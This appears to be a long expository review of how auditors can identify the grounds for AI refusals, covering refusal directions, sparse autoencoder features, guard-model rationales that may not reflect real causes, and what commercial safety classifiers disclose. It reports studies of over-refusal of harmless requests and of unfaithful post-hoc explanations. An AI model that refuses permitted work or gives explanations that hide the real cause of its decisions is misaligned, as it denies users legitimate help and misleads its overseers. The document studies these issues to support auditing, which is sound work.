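An auditor can change a request to any system and see whether the decision changes, but this finds only the grounds that the auditor thought to test. An auditor who works for the developer, or who studies a model with public weights, can also record what happens inside the model before it refuses. If a refusal caused by an attack plan left a different trace from one caused by a nationality, the auditor could use the trace to identify the ground of each refusal. Researchers have found traces of this general kind, but it is harder to tell from them why the model refused a particular request.

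### Directions and features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, each list has 3,584 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. To find out what refusal looks like in that space, researchers average the activations for prompts the model should refuse and subtract the average for harmless prompts:

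$$r = \bar a_{\text{refuse}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is a direction that researchers can add to the activations while the model answers (steering) to see whether refusals become more frequent. Zhang and colleagues used such a direction to rank words by how far they push a model towards refusal.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

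A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, gives a finer view by expressing the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a request for malware.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven sets of prompts that test when a model should decline. Some sets are about safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others don't involve harm, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each set, the researchers computed a direction from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

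In Gemma, the typical cosine similarity between two sets was 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same set had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, so the differences between sets are not just noise. But the typical figure hides a wide range:

| Two sets of refusals | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
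| Hate speech and treating the model as a person | 0.42 |
| Core safety violations and incomplete questions | 0.13 |

The directions easily separate dangerous requests from unclear ones, but an auditor can usually tell these apart by reading them. The directions for different kinds of harm are much closer together. Ten of the eleven sets share one pool of harmless prompts, which probably makes their directions look more alike than they are. None of the sets isolates an improper ground such as nationality.

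The researchers then strengthened each direction in turn on 200 test prompts, half of them harmful. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts, but its refusal rate on the harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions converge to near-identical behaviour at high strength but remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

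With that qualification, the result resembles a general verdict inside the network. Each category has its own direction, but pushing along any of them makes refusal more likely, much as any one category can set OpenAI's overall moderation flag. An auditor who measured only how close the model was to refusing would learn little about the ground for refusing.

The wording of the refusals depended on which direction the researchers strengthened. When they strengthened the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited its inability to act. With the direction for inappropriate topics, all of them cited safety or ethics. The link was looser in Llama 3 and Qwen, whose refusals most often cited safety even with the first direction.

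### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues looked at sparse autoencoder features. For each of the eleven sets, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384 in a layer) whose activity best separated correctly refused prompts from correctly answered ones. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, were on every list. Other features were specific to a few kinds of refusal, such as legal disclaimers.

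The reported size of the core, about 5% of the features, must be slightly too high. Every feature in the core is on all eleven lists, so the core can't be larger than the overlap between any two lists. In the paper's pairwise comparisons, the two least similar lists shared only 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers. The core is therefore at most 4.5% to 4.8% of the features, depending on the layer, which hardly affects the argument.

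The features' labels are a bigger problem for an auditor. GPT-4 wrote them from the 20 prompts that activated each feature most strongly. It labelled one feature as requests with missing or external content when the prompts came from all the datasets, but as requests for malware and for publishing people's private details when the prompts were only about crimes. An auditor who found this feature active in a refusal and copied the second label into a report could accuse someone of asking for malware when they had only forgotten to attach a file.

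*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found more separation between grounds. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and similar details. In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Disabling features tied to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left system-prompt refusals at 100%. Disabling features tied to system-prompt questions reduced system-prompt refusals from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Most of the lost system-prompt refusals became evasive replies, so the model revealed little more than before.

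Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the model more likely refuses through two separate mechanisms than through two detectors feeding one shared mechanism. Their evidence is thin because these tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category. Disabling the harmful-content features in a later layer also affected answers to system-prompt questions, so the two paths may still merge before the model writes its reply. Harmful content and system-prompt questions are also unusually different from each other, and a model that separates them might not separate hate speech from crime.

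In a further experiment, Khindkar and Povarova changed the apparent ground for the model's refusals. When they added the harmful-content direction to ten system-prompt questions, the model still refused over 80% of the time, but phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With a random direction, the rate was at most 2.2. Part of the increase reflects only a change in the wording of refusals, because the phrases they counted include "I cannot provide".

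### Ground or topic?

An internal signal can match the category of a request but be unrelated to the decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise ten categories of harm from a model's activations at the last token of harmful prompts. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the classifier scored the right one higher 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. It still averaged 90% using activations from the first block of the network, where the model has done very little processing. The classifier was probably detecting the topic from the words, long before the model reached a decision to refuse.

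The same would be true of message A, which asks for help with an attack and mentions a nationality. An auditor could almost certainly detect the nationality in the model's activations, because the model has to represent it to understand the message. Detecting it wouldn't show that nationality contributed to the refusal.

Joad and colleagues tried to separate a prompt's topic from the ground for refusing it. Each of their sets covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all eleven, so topic alone can't explain the differences between directions. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal, then computed new directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the relevant count by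 at most seven, and two moved it slightly the wrong way. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests clearly supports this.

### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

The signals for harm and refusal can appear at different points in the input. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations in three open models at the end of the user's text and again after the formatting markers that follow it. The study paid special attention to the models' mistakes, such as refusing to explain how to "strangle options" (a trading strategy).

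At the end of the user's text, these wrongly refused prompts resembled harmless requests. After the formatting markers, they resembled harmful requests that the model had refused. Harmful requests that the model had answered showed the opposite pattern.

A steering experiment gives better evidence that the two signals have different functions. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, strengthening the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although in ordinary use it made the model refuse harmless requests.

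The ground was also easier to read at the earlier point. In Qwen2, the harm direction for requests involving hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Joad and colleagues, who measured only the later point, found a lower typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but that range includes refusals unrelated to harm. Among their four sets from SorryBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, the similarities were 0.73 to 0.92, which fits the Qwen2 result better. For harmful requests, much of the information about the ground may therefore fade from the signal as the refusal forms.

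This separation could help an auditor find false refusals. A detector based on the harm signal classified 79% to 100% of the wrongly refused prompts as harmless, depending on the model. But those prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the harmless examples used to build the detector, which probably made the task easier. Zhao and colleagues warn that the detector can fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It also missed 45% of the harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, so a low harm reading doesn't prove that a request is harmless.

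Joad and colleagues also found that wrong refusals look different from proper ones inside Gemma. The direction that separates refused from answered harmless prompts had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.39 with the direction for proper refusals. That is encouraging for auditors, but it does not fully agree with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. Joad and colleagues measured among the formatting markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that wrong and proper refusals looked alike. Zhao and colleagues did not study Gemma, so a difference between models may explain the different results.

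Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. The harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same midway through the network, with cosine similarities of about 0.9 or higher. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer.

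The harm signal could still cause refusals. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened it at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts. So the model could detect harm in a language without that signal leading to a refusal.

This weakens an inference from translation tests. GPT-5.2 refused certain neutral sentence templates in English but never in Swahili, which suggested it was reacting to the English wording. If GPT-5.2 works like Sarvam-30B, it could have flagged the content internally in both languages but refused only in English. Sarvam-30B is a single model of a particular design, so this is only a possibility, but an outside auditor couldn't rule it out from the answers alone.

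### When disabling one component changes nothing

To test whether an output depended on a signal, researchers disable the network component that carries it and see whether the output changes. This but-for test can fail in the same way as one applied to an "or" rule, because if several components carry the same signal, disabling one may not change the output. The best measurements of this problem come from tasks other than refusal.

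Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small networks to sort lists of numbers. Some components got high scores from a gradient-based attribution method but seemed unimportant when disabled individually. Disabling them one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but disabling them together reduced it by 43.8 points. In two of the ten training runs, disabling them together reduced accuracy to zero, even though disabling them one at a time had reduced it by an average of less than 3 points.

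The joint loss is about four times the sum of the individual losses. Each run had about three or four such attention heads (components that pass information between tokens), and their separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points. Ye's figure of 14 times compares the loss from the whole group with the loss from one head. A fourfold difference is still strong evidence that the heads were compensating for one another.

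Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied models that read both images and text. They showed a model a blue strawberry, for example, and asked what colour strawberries usually are. In Qwen-VL 7B, disabling a group of 21 attention heads changed 68% of the answers that had correctly relied on general knowledge. For 85.5% of those changed answers, disabling any single head would not have changed the answer, so testing the heads one by one would have missed most of the group's effect.

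The amount of redundancy depends on the model. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding figure was 35.3%, and disabling just one head changed 59% of the answers. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for redundancy and has to test groups of components in the model under study.

More than one set of components may also have been enough to produce a decision. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model,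 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. In such cases, a report that names one subset as "the" cause omits another that was also enough, just as a search that shortens a prompt and returns only one trigger omits the others.

In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. The neurons contributed to the answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question. An auditor could likewise mistake a component that contributes to every refusal for the trace of a particular ground. To check, the auditor could replace the component's activations with those from a request that the model refused on a different ground.

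There is some evidence that refusal itself has backup mechanisms. Joad and colleagues cite a study in which Prakash and colleagues found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A test that disables only the active features would miss the dormant ones.

### Combining internal evidence with edited requests

Suppose an open model refuses the harmless message B, which contains the word "exploit" and a nationality. A weak harm signal inside the model would suggest a false refusal, perhaps caused by a surface cue, but wouldn't show which cue. The auditor might then disable the features that respond to the nationality and find that the model still refuses. The nationality may have played no part, other components may also represent it, or the word "exploit" may have been enough to cause the refusal on its own.

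The simplest way to check the last explanation is to vary the nationality in a version without "exploit". If the nationality makes a refusal more likely, the auditor knows that it matters without finding every component that carries it. Internal evidence can then help explain how it affects the decision. If naming the nationality strengthens the harm signal, the model has probably learned to associate that nationality with danger. If only the refusal signal changes, the model may have learned to refuse such messages without associating the nationality with danger. The distinction could help engineers choose new training examples.

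Because internal signals vary by degree, they might also reveal overdetermined refusals. Removing one of two sufficient triggers could weaken the refusal signal even if the model still refuses, just as Delaunay's log-odds fell while the probability barely moved. None of these refusal studies tested this on prompts with two known triggers. The categories in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* can overlap, but that experiment tested only whether a classifier could recognise them.

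Features can also suggest triggers that the auditor hadn't thought of. If an unexpected feature is active in many false refusals, the auditor can look at the text that activates it and write edits to test whether that kind of text causes the refusals. A wrong label for the feature wastes only a few queries, because the auditor relies on the edits to confirm the trigger.

Most outside auditors can't run these experiments on commercial models because the activations are not public. Even access to the answering model may not be enough. If a separate input classifier blocked message B, the answering model never processed it, and any trace of the ground for blocking it would be in the classifier.

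## Whether the reasons a system states match the causes

Most auditors can't look inside the classifier that blocked a request, but the refusal may include a reason. This could be a category label, a list of labels with scores, a quoted policy clause or a written explanation. A stated reason is faithful if it names what caused the decision.

When a decision is overdetermined, a stated reason can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose the example filter, which blocks on H ∨ K ∨ N, sent the notice "contains a listed word" to the administrator who wrote message B. The notice would be true, because "exploit" was enough for the block, but the administrator would learn nothing about the nationality rule. An auditor therefore has to check whether the stated reason contributed to the decision and whether an unstated one did too.

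### What guard models return

Guard models are safety classifiers built from language models. Most of them output only a safety label, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). Some newer ones return more. The model in *OmniGuard* (2025) gives a verdict, the categories that the input violates, and a written critique. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an open model family from Alibaba with 28 risk categories. The model's first token is its decision, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The model then writes an explanation if the operator wants one.

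OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the operator puts in the prompt. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes several output formats. The shortest is a single 0 or 1, and another adds one policy category. The fullest also lists the numbers of the rules that apply and gives a short rationale.

The guide advises operators to define which policy is dominant when a text violates several. This suits a moderation queue that allows one label per item, but it can discard the other grounds, so an auditor should also ask for the list of violated rules. Even a complete list covers only what is in the policy. It would omit the nationality in message B, because no sensible policy makes naming a nationality a violation.

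### Explanations written after the decision

A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The explanation may still be right, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it is. *RealGuard* (2026) distinguishes guards that only classify, guards that write a rationale first, and guards that classify first and explain later. Classifying first is faster, which matters for a system that checks every message.

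gpt-oss-safeguard is a mixed case. The guide tells operators to ask it to "decide, then justify briefly", but the model also reasons in a separate channel before it gives any output. That earlier reasoning could have influenced the verdict, so it is better evidence than the rationale. It isn't fully reliable either. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

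The way developers train guards to explain their decisions also casts doubt on whether the explanations give the real causes. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the policy, the text and the correct decision, and had it write a rationale for that decision. They then discarded rationales that misapplied the policy or didn't support the decision. A guard trained on the rest learns to argue well from the policy, but it sees no rationales that attribute a decision to a nationality or a harmless word, because the filter would have removed them. If the guard learns to react to such a cue anyway, its explanation will presumably still name an acceptable ground.

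In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tie the explanation more closely to the decision. Their guard compresses a teacher model's analysis into internal representations, predicts the label from them, and can later reconstruct the written reasoning from them. But one of their main measures of a reconstruction is its similarity to the teacher's reasoning. A close match shows that the guard can reproduce what the teacher would have written, but the guard may have blocked the text for a different reason.

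Models will readily justify decisions they didn't make. The prompts in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) rely on this by stating a fixed decision and asking only for a justification. The paper also summarises an experiment by Turpin and colleagues on questions about social groups, in which the models' written reasoning often rationalised answers influenced by a stereotype without mentioning the stereotyped feature. If a nationality caused a refusal but the system cited a policy clause, that would be the same kind of failure.

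A model can justify its decision more easily when the prompt contains the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which studies how models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, points out that a model given the definitions and labels can produce a fluent justification just by asserting that the text fits them. The models in the study also often cited emoji and hashtags as grounds, but the paper does not establish whether these reliably trigger any label.

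When a model refuses to answer, the reason it states may also differ from the cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sorts the reasons models gave for refusing into length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk. Refusals citing content policy increased markedly with GPT-5, although the texts were mostly Wikipedia articles. The researchers treat these reasons as language the models learned to use when refusing, and don't assume the reasons describe how the models decided.

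### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

Reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it, but doesn't always. Wang and colleagues found guards that identified a harm in their reasoning and then labelled the text safe. They also found reasoning that supported a harmless reading, followed by the label "unsafe". The second mismatch is useful to an auditor looking for improper grounds, because if the written reasoning gives no ground for blocking, it leaves out whatever caused the block.

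Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a combined score:

$$S = \lambda\,S_{\text{policy}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{decision}}$$

$S_{\text{policy}}$ measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, $S_{\text{decision}}$ measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and λ sets their relative weight. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on prompts from 8.02 to 9.39 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.9 to 81.6.

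A high score on this measure doesn't show that a reason is complete. If a guard's reasoning on message B cited "exploit", applied a clause about exploits correctly and concluded "unsafe", it would score well on both parts, whether or not the nationality was also enough to produce that verdict. Wang and colleagues recognise a related problem, that a model may learn to write plausible rationales while it decides through partly separate internal representations, so they also trained the model to keep the two processes linked. DPO, a standard training method without this step, scored 9.65 for consistency, compared with 9.36 for their method in the same comparison. The gap may be noise, since the untrained model scored 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another. Still, the score evidently can't be used to distinguish a guard with linked processes from one without them.

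### Moderation decisions with quoted policy

A quoted clause is more specific than a category label, and an auditor can at least check that the policy contains it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected such quotations from models they had asked to moderate 4,000 posts under the policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules. Each model first chose a single label or "no moderation". Later in the same conversation, it had to explain the decision in two or three sentences and copy out the policy text behind it. The researchers told the models not to describe their reasoning or any alternatives they had considered.

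The researchers compared the quotations on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. When the two models chose the same label, the rules they cited most often were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When they chose different labels, the correlation was 0.58.

These figures measure whether the models cite the same rules, which is useful for finding unclear parts of a policy, but not whether those rules caused the decisions. A model that chose a label because of a surface cue and then looked up the matching clause would produce the same pattern, because the label largely determines which clause to quote.

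Allowing only one label per post also hid other grounds for a decision. One post insulted Christ in crude sexual language. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance and focused on the attack on Christians, while Qwen3.5 labelled it rude and focused on the language. Both grounds are plausible, and either model might have detected both, but its explanation had to justify the one label it gave.

### Testing a stated reason

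An auditor can test a stated reason directly by removing what it cites and seeing whether the decision changes, then doing the same with a possible cause it doesn't mention. Suppose a filter blocks message B and gives the word "exploit" as its reason. The table shows what the test would find under different rules.

| What blocks the message | Word removed | Nationality removed | Both removed | The stated reason is |
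|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word only | allowed | blocked | allowed | true and complete |
| either one | blocked | blocked | allowed | true but incomplete |
| the nationality only | blocked | allowed | allowed | false |
| both together | allowed | allowed | allowed | true but incomplete |

In the second row, an auditor who removes only the word might wrongly accuse the system of inventing its reason. The message stays blocked, as it does when the reason is false, but the word was enough for the block. If a decision stays the same without its stated ground, the stated reason is incomplete or false, and the auditor needs further tests to tell which. Removing only the unstated ground doesn't settle it either, because the first two rows then give the same result. The results from all the combinations distinguish the four cases.

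Rastogi (2026) ran a version of this test outside moderation in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* A model chose between candidates with short profiles, then named something missing from the profile of one it had rejected. In one case, Llama 3.1 said it had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about a director's death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change the choice.

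The overall results were much weaker than this example. The main comparison, with three models and four candidates, had about 380 cases. In 25 of them, only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited candidate, and in 7, only the irrelevant sentence did, so the net effect was less than five percentage points. For three other models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

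Overdetermination could explain part of this small effect, because a candidate may have had several faults and repairing one wouldn't be enough. The repaired candidate also had to overtake the model's first choice, whereas a blocked message only has to fall below a threshold. The small effect therefore doesn't show that most of the stated reasons were false. But about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained what the model said it lacked. An auditor can check a refusal notice the same way, without an experiment, by looking for the cited word in the message.

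The clearest effect was unrelated to the content of the reason. In tests with six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the candidate the model had named or to one it hadn't mentioned. In 36 cases only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and in 9 only the second did. A test without control edits could have counted such changes as support for the stated reason. The program that read the models' answers also introduced errors. An early version recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the answers Rastogi could check, and would have produced six significant effects instead of four.

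Rastogi describes another version of the test, by Atanasova and colleagues, who insert something that changes a model's prediction and check whether the explanation mentions it. For refusals, an auditor could add the nationality to messages that the system allows. If some of them are then blocked and the notices cite only a cybersecurity clause, the notices omit a known cause. As before, starting from allowed messages keeps other triggers from masking the effect.

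If a guard reads its policy from the prompt, an auditor can also edit the policy while keeping the message the same. *Policy Over Purpose* reports such an experiment on ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. The researchers added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses of slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory uses. The statement evidently had some effect, but it also affected uses it didn't cover. Both shifts are small compared with the threshold of 0.5, so an auditor who saw only the final decisions would have missed much of the effect.

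Deleting a quoted clause, like deleting a word, can fail as a test because another part of the policy may cover the same message. Majumdar and colleagues ran their models with and without the general principles and the detailed rules, always keeping a short definition of each label. Between 95% and 96% of decisions stayed the same. Many quotations from the longer texts were therefore probably unnecessary for the decision, but they could still have described a reason that the short definition also covered.

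### One question per ground

An itemised verdict avoids much of this guesswork because the classifier gives a separate output for each ground. The example filter would output "yes" for both K and N on message B, so the auditor would know that removing "exploit" wouldn't be enough.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open guard model that works this way. The operator supplies a text and a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The model's score is

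$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are its raw scores for the two answers. A score above 0.5 counts as "yes".

A guard could learn to answer "yes" to any question about a text that looks harmful, which would turn the itemised verdict back into a general one. To prevent this, Shieldstral's developers paired the same text with questions that fit it and questions that don't. For example, if a text encourages someone to set a place on fire while people are asleep, the correct answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a related category. Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3% on a separate set of narrow categories.

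That score can't show whether Shieldstral reports two related grounds when both are present, because the evaluation assigned each text to exactly one of 52 narrow categories. For both the evaluation and the artificial training pairs, a language model wrote texts that fit one category and avoided a related one.

Separate questions also give more chances for a false alarm. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) judges each policy separately, and a text counts as a violation if it violates any of them. Majumdar and colleagues used the same rule when they asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per harm label. Shieldstral flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts, while human annotators flagged 2.7%. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of about 4% per question would be enough to produce this. Ordinary misjudgement could also be part of the explanation, because Bluesky's policy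 may have been unfamiliar to Shieldstral, even though its developers built it for many kinds of content. The researchers then kept only the label with the highest score, which discarded the record of Shieldstral's answers to each question.

A longer list of grounds is less likely to be entirely right. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. The larger version was correct in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI also says that each added policy slightly lowers accuracy, and recommends trying different numbers of policies.

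Putting all the questions in one request is more efficient, but the answers can affect one another. Delaunay asked five decision models a multiple-choice question and a yes/no question about the same text, together and separately. In Tev1-0.8B, asking them together flipped 11.7% of the yes/no answers across 900 texts, and 22.4% in a subset of 450. In the larger Tev1-4B, the figures were 0.1% and 0.2%. Size alone doesn't prevent this, though, since the figure for Clef-27B, the largest of the five, was 16.9%.

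The order of the questions explains much of the effect. These models process a request from start to finish, so an earlier question can influence how they handle a later one. When Delaunay put the yes/no question first, the share of flipped answers in Tev1-0.8B fell from 22.4% to 0.9%. The share was also 0.9% when the other question was only whether the text was in English, so the extra length wasn't the main problem. Delaunay recommends asking safety-critical questions alone unless tests on the model have shown that bundling them with other questions is harmless. Bundling is especially risky in an audit, because a "yes" on one ground could produce a "yes" on the next, making the decision falsely look overdetermined.

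Even with separate requests, an itemised verdict covers only the grounds someone thought to ask about. If a guard has learned to associate a nationality with hacking, mentioning the nationality may raise its score on the question about cyberattacks. The verdict would then list an acceptable ground without revealing the effect of the nationality. But the separate scores make the cause easier to find by experiment. An auditor can change the nationality in message B and check whether the score for any question changes, which may happen even if the message stays blocked.

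### How people judge stated reasons

People who read a stated reason can judge whether it fits the decision, but not whether it caused the decision. Two researchers on the Bluesky study reviewed the posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had disagreed. For each post, they chose the better decision and, separately, the model whose quotations better supported its own decision. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for quotations. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the reviewers agreed on the better quotations in 60% of cases but on the better decision in only 40%. A well-chosen quotation is therefore weak evidence that a decision was right. The reviewers also had no stake in the posts, and users who know what they meant by a blocked message might judge the reasons differently.

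People can also supply reasons for choices they never made. In an experiment that Rastogi cites, participants chose a face and then received a different one presented as their choice. At most 26% noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred it. A human reviewer who sees an automatic block before reading the message might likewise come up with a plausible reason for it. A company could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge the message before they see the system's verdict and stated reason.

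## What deployed systems disclose and what outsiders have measured

An outside auditor of a commercial service has to start from what the service returns when it blocks a request. Some services return a single word, and others return a score for every category of harm.

### One category per refusal

When a safety classifier stops a request to a Claude model, the response includes a category and a short explanation. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 lists five categories. "Cyber" and "bio" cover help with cyberattacks and biological harm, "frontier_llm" covers help with competing AI models, and "reasoning_extraction" covers requests for the model's internal reasoning. "General_harms" covers the rest of the usage policy. If a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation are both null. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so customers shouldn't expect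 a label later.

The format has room for only one category, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the service chooses it when several classifiers fire on the same request. The service might report the first classifier to fire, the one with the highest score or the one listed first in a fixed order. A request refused as "cyber" may therefore have triggered a biology classifier too.

Anthropic charges for "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" refusals even when the model has written nothing, but not for "cyber" or "general_harms" refusals. The category also determines which other model, if any, Anthropic recommends for a retry. If a request has both cyber and biological grounds for refusal, the assigned category could determine whether the customer pays for the refusal and which model answers instead.

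Some refusals have no category because no classifier produced them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier refusals from failed input checks and from refusals by the answering model. Failed input checks return an error code, and the answering model's refusals arrive as ordinary text. An auditor who counts only labelled refusals will miss every request the answering model declined.

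### Answers from a different model

Customers can have Anthropic's service automatically retry a refused request on another model. For about an hour afterwards, the service sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and its purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that the first model would predictably decline again.

Suppose Claude Fable 5 declines the administrator's question about an exploit, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The administrator then asks for a translation of the answer, and this request goes to Opus 4.8 without reaching Fable 5. The response has no marker for a switch, because no model declined the request. The only signs that Fable 5 was skipped are the name of the answering model and a list of attempts that doesn't include Fable 5. An auditor who treats every change of model as a block will wrongly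 count the translation as blocked, while one who looks only for refusals will wrongly record that Fable 5 allowed it.

Automatic retries could also spoil a crossed design. The service recognises a conversation by a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its earlier part and shares the record across the customer's organisation. If every version of a test message follows the same opening exchange, a refusal of one version might send the others to the fallback model. An auditor can avoid this by leaving automatic retries off and starting a fresh conversation for each test.

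Even without retries, an earlier message can cause a later refusal. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the refused turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will go on. A harmless question can therefore be refused, however it is worded, if the refused turn is still in the conversation.

The account can also affect the result, as with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved security professionals classifiers that block less, in three tiers of access.

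### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI uses the "cyber_policy" error for suspensions and, for organisations whose data it doesn't retain, also for individual requests that look suspicious. These organisations can't tell from the error code whether to change the request or appeal a suspension.

OpenAI's safeguards can also slow or reroute a request without blocking it. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, so a slow answer could mean that a request triggered a safeguard but not strongly enough to be blocked. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described how its coding tool Codex rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice, although the request logs recorded which model answered.

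The interface is another possible confounder. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces cyber refusals for approved users, but according to OpenAI's help page, GPT-6.1 Terra keeps its standard safeguards when developers use it through the older Chat Completions interface. An approved customer could therefore get different results by sending the same question to the same model through different interfaces.

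Google's disclosures depend on the product. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API returns one error code for a block, "safety", which doesn't name the category of harm, although Google's own web tool shows the category and its probability. On Google Cloud, a blocked prompt gets one of three codes, two of which are "other" and "unspecified". According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked answer comes with probability and severity ratings for four categories and a flag on any category that caused the block. In Google's example, "dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95 and the other three categories score between 0.11 and 0.23, so the reader can see that no other category had a similar score.

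Microsoft's service comes closest to reporting each reason for a decision separately. According to *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, it gives a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and records whether each one led to a block. Separate detectors report other problems, such as attempts to override the model's instructions. Customers can get these results even from filters that they have set not to block, so an auditor can turn off blocking for one filter and still see whether it would have blocked the content.

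| Service | What a block returns | Can it show two grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, classifier refusal | one of five categories, or null | no |
| OpenAI, cyber safeguards | one error code | no |
| OpenAI, moderation model | a flag and a score per category | yes |
| Gemini API | one of four error codes | no |
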